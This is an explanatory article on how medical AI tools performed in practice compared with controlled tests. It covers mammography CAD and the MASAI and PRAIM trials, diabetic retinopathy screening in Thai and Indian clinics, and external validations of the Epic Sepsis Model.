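| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Recalls per 1,000 mammograms | 101 | 132 | 91 | 87 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In Fenton's study, radiologists recalled 31 more women per 1,000 and performed 20% more biopsies after they began using CAD, but found almost no additional cancers. The rise in sensitivity may be due to chance, because only 156 of the mammograms read with CAD were from women with cancer. These results may not apply to radiologists with more experience of CAD, or to digital mammograms, which were replacing film. Lehman and colleagues therefore studied only digital mammograms, and found no benefit from CAD even when they excluded each radiologist's first year of using it.

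The harm was probably smaller than it first appeared. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, summarised in NEJM Clinician, found that at the centres that adopted CAD, specificity fell by only half a percentage point and sensitivity did not change.

Radiologists using CAD did find more cancer *in situ*, meaning abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk duct or lobule where they began. Some of these cancers would never harm the woman. In the study by Lehman and colleagues, radiologists found 1.2 *in situ* cancers per 1,000 with CAD and 0.9 without it, but they found no more invasive cancers with CAD.

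None of these American comparisons was randomised. Lehman and colleagues concede that some radiologists may have used CAD only for difficult mammograms, which would make it look worse than it was. Such selective use is unlikely to have hidden a large benefit in Fenton's study, because six of the seven facilities that adopted CAD used it on every mammogram.

Some evidence did favour CAD. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a 2008 study in which single readers detected a larger share of cancers with CAD and recalled only slightly more women. A British randomised trial of 31,057 women, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), found that one radiologist with CAD detected about as many cancers as two without it. CAD may well have helped when radiologists followed a strict protocol, but American clinics mostly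 gave it to radiologists reading alone and let them use it in their habitual way.

### Why the benefit disappeared

The enriched test sets made the marks look far more useful than they were in a clinic. In the 2003 reader study, the software made 340 marks and correctly marked 16 of the 31 cancers, or one cancer for about every 21 marks. Lehman and colleagues calculated what radiologists would face in ordinary screening if CAD did raise sensitivity by 20%. For every 1,000 women screened, they would find one extra cancer and have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks. Anyone who does this all day will probably start to ignore the marks or recall too many healthy women.

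Radiologists in a reader study also know that researchers will score their answers, and they have no queue of patients waiting for results. According to Diagnostic Imaging, Fenton and his colleagues suggested that radiologists in practice may follow the rules for using CAD less strictly than radiologists in trials do. The rules require them to read each mammogram without CAD first, a step that is easy to skip at the end of a long day.

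Radiologists who rely on the marks made by computer-aided detection (CAD) instead of searching the mammogram themselves can miss cancers, because CAD left many unmarked, including 15 of the 31 in the 2003 test set. Lehman and colleagues cite a reader study in which radiologists were less likely to report a visible mass if the software had not marked it. They also found that 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD had lower sensitivity with it (83.3%) than without it (89.6%). They advise caution about this result, which comes from a subgroup, and these radiologists read only 12% of their mammograms without CAD.

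Payment explains why so many clinics used CAD, though not why it failed. In 2001, radiologists read fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms with CAD. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients. Lehman and colleagues put the national cost at more than $400 million a year. In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, a commentary on their study, Fenton urged Congress to stop paying for CAD and argued that society should not invest broadly in new medical technologies until large studies have proved that they work in practice.

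### A trial inside the Swedish screening programme

Newer systems use deep learning, in which a program learns to recognise cancer from many labelled images. One of them, Transpara, learned from more than 200,000 examinations, including some that showed tumours radiologists had overlooked at the time.

The MASAI trial tested Transpara in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022 and had no exclusion criteria. Women learned about the trial from their ordinary screening invitation and could decline to take part at their appointment. Of the 106,106 women who came, 172 declined. The trial sample was therefore almost identical to the population that uses the service, which is very rare for a trial.

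Two radiologists normally read every Swedish screening mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that changed this for the AI group. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, and the radiologist looked at the images without the marks before displaying them. Radiologists had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Sixteen radiologists took part, and before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

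*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. The rate was 29% higher in the AI group (margin of error 9% to 51%). The number of false alarms was almost equal, at 772 in the AI group and 765 in the control group. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

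Finding more cancers does not help women if the additional ones were harmless. Interval cancers are a better measure, because screening failed to catch them and they tend to be more dangerous. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 cases) and 1.76 in the control group (93 cases). This difference could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, but Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced it as "fewer missed cancer cases". The trial did achieve its stated aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, with little more than half the readings.

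Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group, up from 73.8% in the control group. They divided the number of cancers found at screening by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 338 ÷ (338 + 82) for the AI group and 262 ÷ (262 + 93) for the control group. About two thirds of the rise therefore comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening. The rest comes from the AI group's 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the 76 would probably have been found at the next screening, when they were larger, and others might never have caused trouble. Later screening rounds will show how many of each there were. The results give some reason for optimism, because 53 of the 76 were invasive, most of the additional invasive cancers were small, and the AI group had no more low-grade *in situ* cancers than the control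 group.

### Radiologists who chose when to use the tool

The German study PRAIM followed a different product, Vara MG, in routine use. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 who were screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of the authors worked for Vara, which sells the product.

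Two radiologists still read every examination. Each could use either their usual software or a viewer with two AI functions. One function tagged more than half of all examinations as normal. The other, called the safety net, alerted radiologists who were about to dismiss an examination that the AI rated as highly suspicious. The AI group consisted of examinations for which at least one of the two radiologists had used the AI viewer.

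The freedom to choose a viewer nearly ruined the comparison. Radiologists could see in their worklist which examinations were tagged normal before they chose, and some read those quickly in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The AI viewer at first had no synchronised zoom, which helps with difficult images, and notes made in one viewer did not display well in another when colleagues met to discuss a case. As a result, the examinations most likely to show cancer went disproportionately to the control group.

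An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose the AI viewer has no effect. Of 10,000 examinations, 6,000 are tagged normal and contain no cancers, and the other 4,000 are untagged and contain 15 cancers per 1,000. Radiologists use the AI viewer for 5,000 of the tagged examinations and 1,000 of the untagged ones.

| | Tagged normal | Not tagged | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
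| AI viewer | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| Usual software | 1,000 | 3,000 | 11.3 |
| AI viewer, after weighting | 833 | 750 | 7.1 |
| Usual software, after weighting | 833 | 750 | 7.1 |

In the first two rows, a useless viewer appears to miss most cancers. Eisemann and colleagues learned of the problem while still collecting data and replaced their planned analysis with a method called overlap weighting. For each examination, they estimated the probability *p* that it would end up in the AI group, given its tag and the radiologists who read it. An examination in the AI group counts as 1 − *p*, and one in the control group counts as *p*. In the example, *p* is 5/6 for tagged examinations, so the 5,000 in the AI group count as 5,000 × 1/6 = 833, and the 1,000 in the control group count as 1,000 × 5/6 = 833. After weighting, both groups have the same mix and the false difference disappears.

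The imbalance in PRAIM was much milder, with normal tags on 59% of examinations in the AI group and 53% in the control group. Before weighting, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without it. After weighting, they found 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without it, a difference of 17.6% (margin of error 5.7% to 30.8%). Weighting changed the recall rates even more. Before weighting, the rates were 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without it. After weighting, they were 37.4 and 38.3. The finding that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on the weighting.

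Adjustment made matters worse in Rothwell's carotid surgery example, because nobody had recorded which patients looked frail. The PRAIM researchers had better information for adjustment. Radiologists told them why they switched viewers, and the computer had stored the tag for every examination, including those read without AI. Other reasons for switching could still have biased the result. Eisemann and colleagues tested for this by replacing the AI with a sham intervention that should have shown no effect. The sham showed an increase of 0.8%, but the margin of error ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias remains possible.

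Counting the cancers found through the safety net is a way to check the result without weighting. In the AI group, radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 alerts, and 204 of those women had cancer. Those cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women screened, close to the weighted difference of 1.0. This is an upper limit on the extra cancers found because of the alerts, since the second radiologist might have caught some of them anyway.

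The normal tags may have led radiologists to miss a small number of cancers. Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group, and 25 among 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. Chance or differences between radiologists could explain the gap, but so could some radiologists looking less carefully when they saw the tag, as they may have done with masses that older CAD software left unmarked.

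### Why the two studies agree, and what remains untested

The newer software raises far fewer false alarms, so radiologists have good reason to keep paying attention to its warnings. In PRAIM, radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and found 204 cancers through them, or one for every 11 alerts. Even on optimistic assumptions, CAD produced thousands of false marks for each additional cancer. Lång and colleagues report that in MASAI, 72% of the women whom radiologists recalled from the top 1% of risk had cancer.

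MASAI also resembled practice much more closely than the early CAD studies did. Cancer was as common among the women in the trial as it is in normal screening, the radiologists made decisions about real patients, and the trial lasted 20 months, long enough for any novelty to wear off. The women only had to attend as usual, so their motivation could not change the effect the way it can with an app.

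Still, the two studies tested different products used in different ways, and PRAIM does not confirm MASAI's most attractive result, the saving in radiologists' time, because it always kept two readers. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations the AI tagged as normal, the workload would have fallen by 57% and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, but no clinic tried this. The benefit may also depend heavily on how radiologists and software share the work. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which one radiologist plus AI found only 4–5% more cancers than two radiologists.

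Neither study shows what would happen in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram and there is no second reading to eliminate. Radiologists in the American study by Lehman and colleagues recalled about 9% of women, compared with 2% in MASAI, so an AI tool would be working with radiologists who have very different habits. MASAI's radiologists all worked at one unit, 14 of the 16 had more than five years' experience, and they used one brand of mammography machine. PRAIM was broader, with 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. MASAI did not record race or ethnicity, though up to 35% of the women it invited came from immigrant backgrounds.

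The products also change. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, compared the Transpara version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave it to about 45% of the interval cancers. The newer version is probably at least as good, but in a programme like MASAI's it would send different women to a second reader. The Swedish team plans to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run later versions on them.

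Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on AI as they grow used to it, which a 20-month trial might not detect. According to ScienceBlog, further randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI in screening.

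## Screening for diabetic eye disease in Thai clinics

Diabetes can make the small blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye, leak or close up. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can lead to blindness, but laser treatment or injections greatly reduce the risk if doctors find the damage in time. Screening programmes therefore regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes. A grader rates each photograph as showing no, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative retinopathy, in which fragile new vessels grow. The grader also checks for swelling of the macula, the centre of the retina. Programmes usually refer patients with moderate or worse retinopathy, or with swelling, to an eye specialist.

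Thailand has too few people to screen for diabetic eye disease. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) report in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* that the country has 1,500 ophthalmologists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. Half of the ophthalmologists work in Bangkok, while most people with diabetes live 100 km or more from a provincial hospital. The national programme, which began in 2013, aimed to screen at least 60% of people with diabetes each year but had not reached 50% in any year. Software that could grade a photograph on the spot looked like an obvious remedy.

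### What the test sets left out

By 2016, Google had trained such software on 128,175 retinal photographs that American ophthalmologists had graded. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, tested it on two other collections, one from American screening sites and one from three French hospitals. The AUC was 0.99 on both. At a threshold suited to screening, sensitivity was 97.5% on the American photographs and 96.1% on the French ones, and specificity was between 93% and 94% on both.

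These figures cover only photographs that most of the ophthalmologists on the grading panel considered good enough to grade. The American photographs came from routine care and several makes of camera, so they were a fair sample of ordinary work before the team removed 1,158 of the 9,946 as not fully gradable. The French hospitals all used the same model of camera, and only 3 of their 1,748 photographs were unusable.

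Gulshan and colleagues also analysed the American collection with the poor-quality photographs included and counted as needing referral. Sensitivity hardly changed, at 96.7%, but specificity fell from 93.4% to 84.0%. The software would have referred 16% of the photographs that the ophthalmologists would have passed, partly because it rejected some that they could read. The abstract reports only the higher figures, from the analysis that excluded the poor-quality photographs.

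Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues tested a later version of the software on photographs from all 13 of Thailand's health regions. They left out 4,595 of 29,943 photographs that the software, the local grader or both had classified as ungradable, and excluded patients with certain other retinal diseases. In the remaining photographs, the software detected 96.8% of cases of moderate or worse retinopathy, compared with 73.4% for the ophthalmologists, nurses and technicians who normally graded for the programme. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusions may have inflated the software's result.

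The 96.8% was probably too high for another reason. Retinal specialists mostly checked cases on which the software and the local grader disagreed. When the two agreed, the study usually treated their answer as correct. The specialists also checked a small sample of the agreed cases and overruled some. Extrapolating from that sample, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues estimated the sensitivity at 86.2% for the software and 61.1% for the local graders.

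Removing unreadable photographs from a trial sample removes patients, just as an age limit does. But a clinic can apply an age limit before screening, while it learns which patients have unreadable photographs only after photographing them. It must then decide what to do with these patients, and an accuracy figure for readable photographs doesn't help with that decision.

### Nurses, dark rooms and slow connections

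*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines what happened when Thai nurses used the software with patients. Beede, a researcher at Google, writes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) that the team regularly visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces over eight months, watched nurses screen patients and interviewed them. A second study, run at the same time, measured the software's accuracy in clinics.

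Before the clinics had the software, nurses emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and usually had an answer one to two weeks later. Most nurses felt able to recognise an abnormal retina but could not say how severe the damage was. Beede and colleagues found that nurses hoped to learn from the software and to use its results as proof when doctors dismissed their readings.

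The software could in principle grade a photograph in less than ten minutes, but it rejected more than a fifth of them, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Its designers had set it to reject photographs below a certain quality to prevent unreliable grades. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and some lost time retaking or editing rejected photographs. The software also ran on remote computers, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only 10 of them in the first two hours.

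Patients whose photographs the tool rejected as ungradable could end up worse off than under the old system. The study's original rules required all of them to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean a long journey and lost wages. Nurses resented this most when they themselves saw no sign of disease in the photograph.

NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because an on-the-spot referral could cost them time and money. If the nurses mainly had in mind patients who lived far away or could not afford a day off, the study will have enrolled too few of them. These patients find it hardest to reach an ophthalmologist without the software, so they benefit most from a correct result at a local clinic but are also harmed most by an unnecessary referral. Without them, the trial's results may overstate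 or understate the software's value.

During the study, the researchers began having eye specialists review ungradable photographs and the patients' records before referring anyone, instead of referring all of these patients automatically. Beede writes that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety. But a large share of photographs once again needed a specialist, and the software was being used because specialists were scarce.

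### Counting the refusals

To see how refusals affect accuracy, suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have disease that needs a specialist. The software refuses the photographs of 20% of these 100 patients and 20% of the other 900. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 95% on the photographs it grades. It therefore grades 80 of the patients with disease and detects it in 76, and it grades 720 of the others and correctly clears 684.

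| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradable photographs only | 76 of 80 (95%) | 684 of 720 (95%) | 112 of 800 |
| All patients, if those refused go home | 76 of 100 (76%) | 864 of 900 (96%) | 112 of 1,000 |
| All patients, if those refused see a specialist | 96 of 100 (96%) | 684 of 900 (76%) | 312 of 1,000 |

The software is the same in every row. If the clinic sends refused patients home, it misses 24 people with disease instead of the 5 expected from a sensitivity of 95%. If it refers them all, it misses 4 but sends 216 people without the disease to a specialist, six times as many as the software's false alarms alone.

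A referral helps only if the patient goes. Suppose that everyone whom the software flags as diseased attends, but only a share *a* of those it refuses. The proportion of diseased patients who reach a specialist is then

*g* × *s* + (1 − *g*) × *a*

where *g* is the share of diseased patients with gradable photographs and *s* is the sensitivity among them. If half of the refused patients make the journey, this is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. A study that counts every refusal as a successful referral would report 96%.

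The result also depends on whose photographs the software rejects. If it rejected photographs from 40 of the 100 patients with disease and the clinic sent those patients home, sensitivity among gradable photographs would still be 95%, but the clinic would detect only 57 of the 100.

### The Thai accuracy study

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports the software's accuracy at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Patients got a result and a recommendation immediately, and regional retina specialists checked every photograph as a precaution. For disease that threatened vision, the software's sensitivity was 91.4% (margin of error 87.1% to 95.0%), compared with 84.8% for the specialists. Specificity was about 95% for both.

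The 91.4% is a good result. It is lower than the 96.8% from the earlier Thai study but higher than that study's corrected figure of 86.2%, and the two studies defined disease differently, so the comparison does not show that the software graded worse in the clinic than on stored photographs. Its ability to recognise retinopathy seems to have carried over to the clinics fairly well, but the clinics were much less suited to what it required of the photographs, the internet connection and patients' time.

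Of the 7,651 patients in the analysis, 31.5% were referred for retinopathy, macular swelling, an ungradable photograph or poor eyesight. Earlier Thai surveys had found sight-threatening disease in only about 6% of people with diabetes, so most of those referred probably did not have it. Some will have had moderate retinopathy or another eye problem that a specialist should see, but that many referrals would strain a health system with few specialists. The study analysed 96.3% of the patients it checked for eligibility, which looks almost as inclusive as the Swedish mammography trial, but that figure might leave out patients whom nurses had already talked out of taking part.

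In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, Yuan and Lee (2022) describe several of the hoped-for benefits as "implied but unproven", including patients being more likely to attend a referral when they hear of it at once. Slow connections and trouble with cameras and their operators still had no tested solutions. Yuan and Lee also point out that the Thai programme's usual graders are not retina specialists, so a clinic that paired the software with them might get less accurate results than the study did. A correct referral also can't save a patient's sight if no specialist is available to treat them.

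### After 600,000 patients in India

The largest set of field results comes from Tamil Nadu in southern India, where the Aravind eye hospitals have used Google's software to screen more than 600,000 people. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), some of whose researchers work for Google, used a random sample of photographs from 45 sites between 2019 and 2023, each graded by three American ophthalmologists. Among gradable photographs, the software's sensitivity for severe or proliferative retinopathy was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%.

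Staff in India took up to three photographs of each eye, and if none was gradable they used drops to widen the pupils and tried again. The software still rejected 20.9% of the 4,537 photographs in the analysis, about the same share as in Thailand, while the ophthalmologists found only 13.1% ungradable. It rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60, compared with 14.9% of those from younger people. Accuracy measured on gradable photographs therefore reflects a younger group of patients than the one that comes to be screened.

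A rough version of the calculation above is possible with the Indian figures. The ophthalmologists found severe or proliferative retinopathy in 146 patients. The software rated 4 of them too low, and since its sensitivity was 97.0%, it must have graded about 134 and given no grade for about 12. If those 12 count as missed, the software recognised about 130 of the 146, or 89%. If they count as referred, the figure is about 97%. In practice all 146 received a referral, because the software had rated the 4 underestimated cases as moderate, which was also grounds for referral.

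Much of this safety came from a low threshold for referral. The software rejected 947 photographs, while ophthalmologists could not grade 596, so they could have graded at least 351 of the photographs the software rejected. Only about 12 of those showed severe or proliferative disease. Some of the other patients had milder disease that justified a referral, but many probably made a trip they would not have needed if an ophthalmologist had looked at their photograph.

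Two gaps make the accuracy figures less certain. Brant and colleagues analysed only photographs on which all three ophthalmologists agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. The ophthalmologists also could not grade some patients' photographs, and nobody knows how many of these patients had severe disease. If refusals count as misses, the true sensitivity among all patients could therefore be lower than 89%.

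Developers could make their software refuse fewer photographs, but it might then miss more disease. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested a different product on 343 people at a public health centre in Moga, in northern India. The product accepted 99.5% of photographs, including nearly all of those that human graders considered ungradable, and its sensitivity for referable retinopathy was 78.9%. The low refusal rate may explain the missed cases, but the study was small and the product may have been weaker in other ways. Of the 50 eyes that the human graders could not assess, 21 had cataracts. A refusal could have been useful for those patients, since a specialist can treat a cataract.

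Better photographs would reduce refusals without this trade-off. The Hospitalist reports an American comparison in which 42.5% of photographs from primary care sites, where medical assistants took them, were ungradable. Screening was more successful in specialist eye clinics, where a trained photographer took the photographs.

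## A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

Google's software recognised diabetic eye disease in clinics about as well as earlier tests had suggested. But when outside researchers checked a program that warns American hospitals of sepsis, it did much worse than its developer had reported.

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection that damages the body's own organs. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) says it accounts for up to 20% of all deaths worldwide. Doctors have to treat it quickly with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. But the early signs are easy to confuse with those of other conditions. An older checklist, based on signs such as temperature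 and pulse, also flagged women in labour, according to Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021).

### The first model and how Epic tested it

Epic Systems sells patient-record software, which 56% of American hospitals and health systems use. In 2018 the company released the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted. Every 15 minutes the model calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient, using data already in the record, such as age, laboratory results and medication. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

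The first version was a penalised logistic regression. This kind of model multiplies each item in the record by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a risk:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …))

Each *x* is an item in the record and each *b* is a weight. The developers estimated the weights from past patients, and every hospital received the same ones. The penalty keeps the weights small unless the data clearly support larger ones, so the model learns fewer accidental patterns.

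Epic developed and validated the model on about 405,000 patient encounters (visits or hospital stays), as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (2021). The encounters came from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. It had tested its own product on past records rather than in a randomised trial, so the result could not show whether the alerts helped patients. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), an early study of five hospitals, found the model moderately accurate and better than the warning score those hospitals were using.

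### The Michigan validation

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63.

At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of those involved sepsis, so about 12% of the alerts were correct. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, for a sensitivity of 33%. Clinicians gave timely antibiotics to 660 of the 843 patients it caught. That leaves 183 patients whom an alert might have helped, or one for every 38 stays flagged.

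Those 183 patients were 7% of the 2,552 who had sepsis. Jercich and others described them as 7% of the patients whom clinicians had missed, which makes the model look worse than it was, because clinicians had not missed all 2,552. Still, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021), a team that responded every time a score passed the threshold would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis in the next four hours.

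Epic disputed the study, and Jercich quotes the company as saying that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up, without the tuning a hospital should do first. Epic also said the study's low threshold suited a rapid-response team willing to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

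The point about the 183 patients is fair, but the threshold cannot explain the low AUC, which summarises performance over all thresholds. A threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the two thirds of cases it missed at 6. As for tuning, Epic did give hospitals a tool for measuring the model's accuracy on their own patients. Hospitals could then change the threshold and what staff did after an alert, but the model's weights stayed the same.

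### Different definitions of sepsis

No single test shows whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers have to define it using patient records. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic relied on billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Wong, Otles and colleagues instead used definitions close to those of two federal health agencies, which rely more on measured signs of inflammation and organ damage.

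Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, conceded that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about how to define sepsis and decide when it began. But he considered Epic's definition imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients. Using that definition, the developers had trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, and had dated each case from the time of recognition.

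Dutta and colleagues measured how much the definition of sepsis alone can change the AUC, using a later version of the model. They applied three common definitions to the same 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Depending on the definition, 1.2%, 2.0% or 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis, and the AUC was 0.94, 0.85 or 0.89 respectively. The largest difference in AUC was 0.09, compared with a gap of 0.13 to 0.20 between Epic's figures and Michigan's. The choice of definition could plausibly account for part of that gap, though the first version of the model may have been more or less sensitive to the definition.

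### Predictions made after treatment had begun

Timing probably mattered more. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They calculated the model's accuracy from each patient's highest score before a cut-off, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs. The earliest was the first sign that clinicians might suspect sepsis, meaning an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen.

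| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before clinicians showed signs of suspecting it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The hospital, the patients and the definition of sepsis are the same in every row. Counting late scores raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.87, an increase larger than the gap between Michigan's result and Epic's.

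The model's inputs, which included antibiotics, help explain this. A doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics could raise the score. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer leaks into the data used to predict it. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) points out that such information can make predictions very accurate but reach the record too late to help anyone.

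Leakage does not explain the whole fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits, but no orders from clinicians. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. Less information is available early in a stay, and this probably accounts for more than half of the Epic model's drop.

The method may also have somewhat understated the model's performance. Patients with sepsis typically met the definition five hours after they arrived, while those without it typically stayed for 86 hours, so they had many more chances to reach a high score. Still, an AUC near 0.5 gives little reason to think that the first version could alert clinicians to sepsis they did not already suspect, at least in this hospital. In reply, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*)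 that other organisations had published evidence of better patient outcomes with the same model.

### Different hospitals

The model might have worked better elsewhere, because Michigan's hospital treats many very ill patients. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a 2023 study in which Patrick Lyons and colleagues examined more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model was less accurate at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Very ill patients often have abnormal readings for other reasons, which makes sepsis harder to pick out. Lyons and colleagues suggest that such models may be most useful in hospitals whose patients are less severely ill.

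The results were also poor in a very different setting. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 encounters at two public emergency departments in Houston, where most patients were Hispanic or Black and many had low incomes. Of the patients who triggered an alert, 31.4% had sepsis at some point in their stay, but only 7.6% developed it in the six hours after the alert. About half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun. Differences between patients affected the first model's accuracy, but late alerts were a problem in both Houston and Michigan.

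### A new model, retrained in each hospital

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the trees before it. Epic also replaced the billing codes with a research definition called Sepsis-3. A patient meets it if clinicians suspect an infection, as shown by a culture and antibiotics, and a standard organ failure score rises by at least two points. Hospitals can now retrain the model on their own past patients. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

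The largest independent test so far is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which covers 227,091 encounters in four health systems. Each system had retrained the model before using it. For comparison, the researchers chose a threshold at each site that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
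|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Scores per patient (median) | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |

The first version ran in the background on the same patients, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, and the second was better at every site. This comparison is fairer than comparing the new figures with the 0.63 from 2021, because the 2021 study covered only patients admitted to hospital, while the new one also included people who went home from the emergency department. Most of these people are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis, which raises the AUC. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.89 among all their patients, 68% of whom went home from the emergency department, but only 0.75 among those it admitted.

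The same effect probably explains part of the variation between the four sites. The AUC was highest at Emory and MetroHealth, where the typical visit lasted about five hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues also suggest that the model is better at detecting infections patients arrive with than those they catch in hospital, which were more common at Michigan and Oregon. Retraining did not make scores interchangeable between sites. A hospital with Michigan's patients that used Emory's threshold of 37 would catch far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

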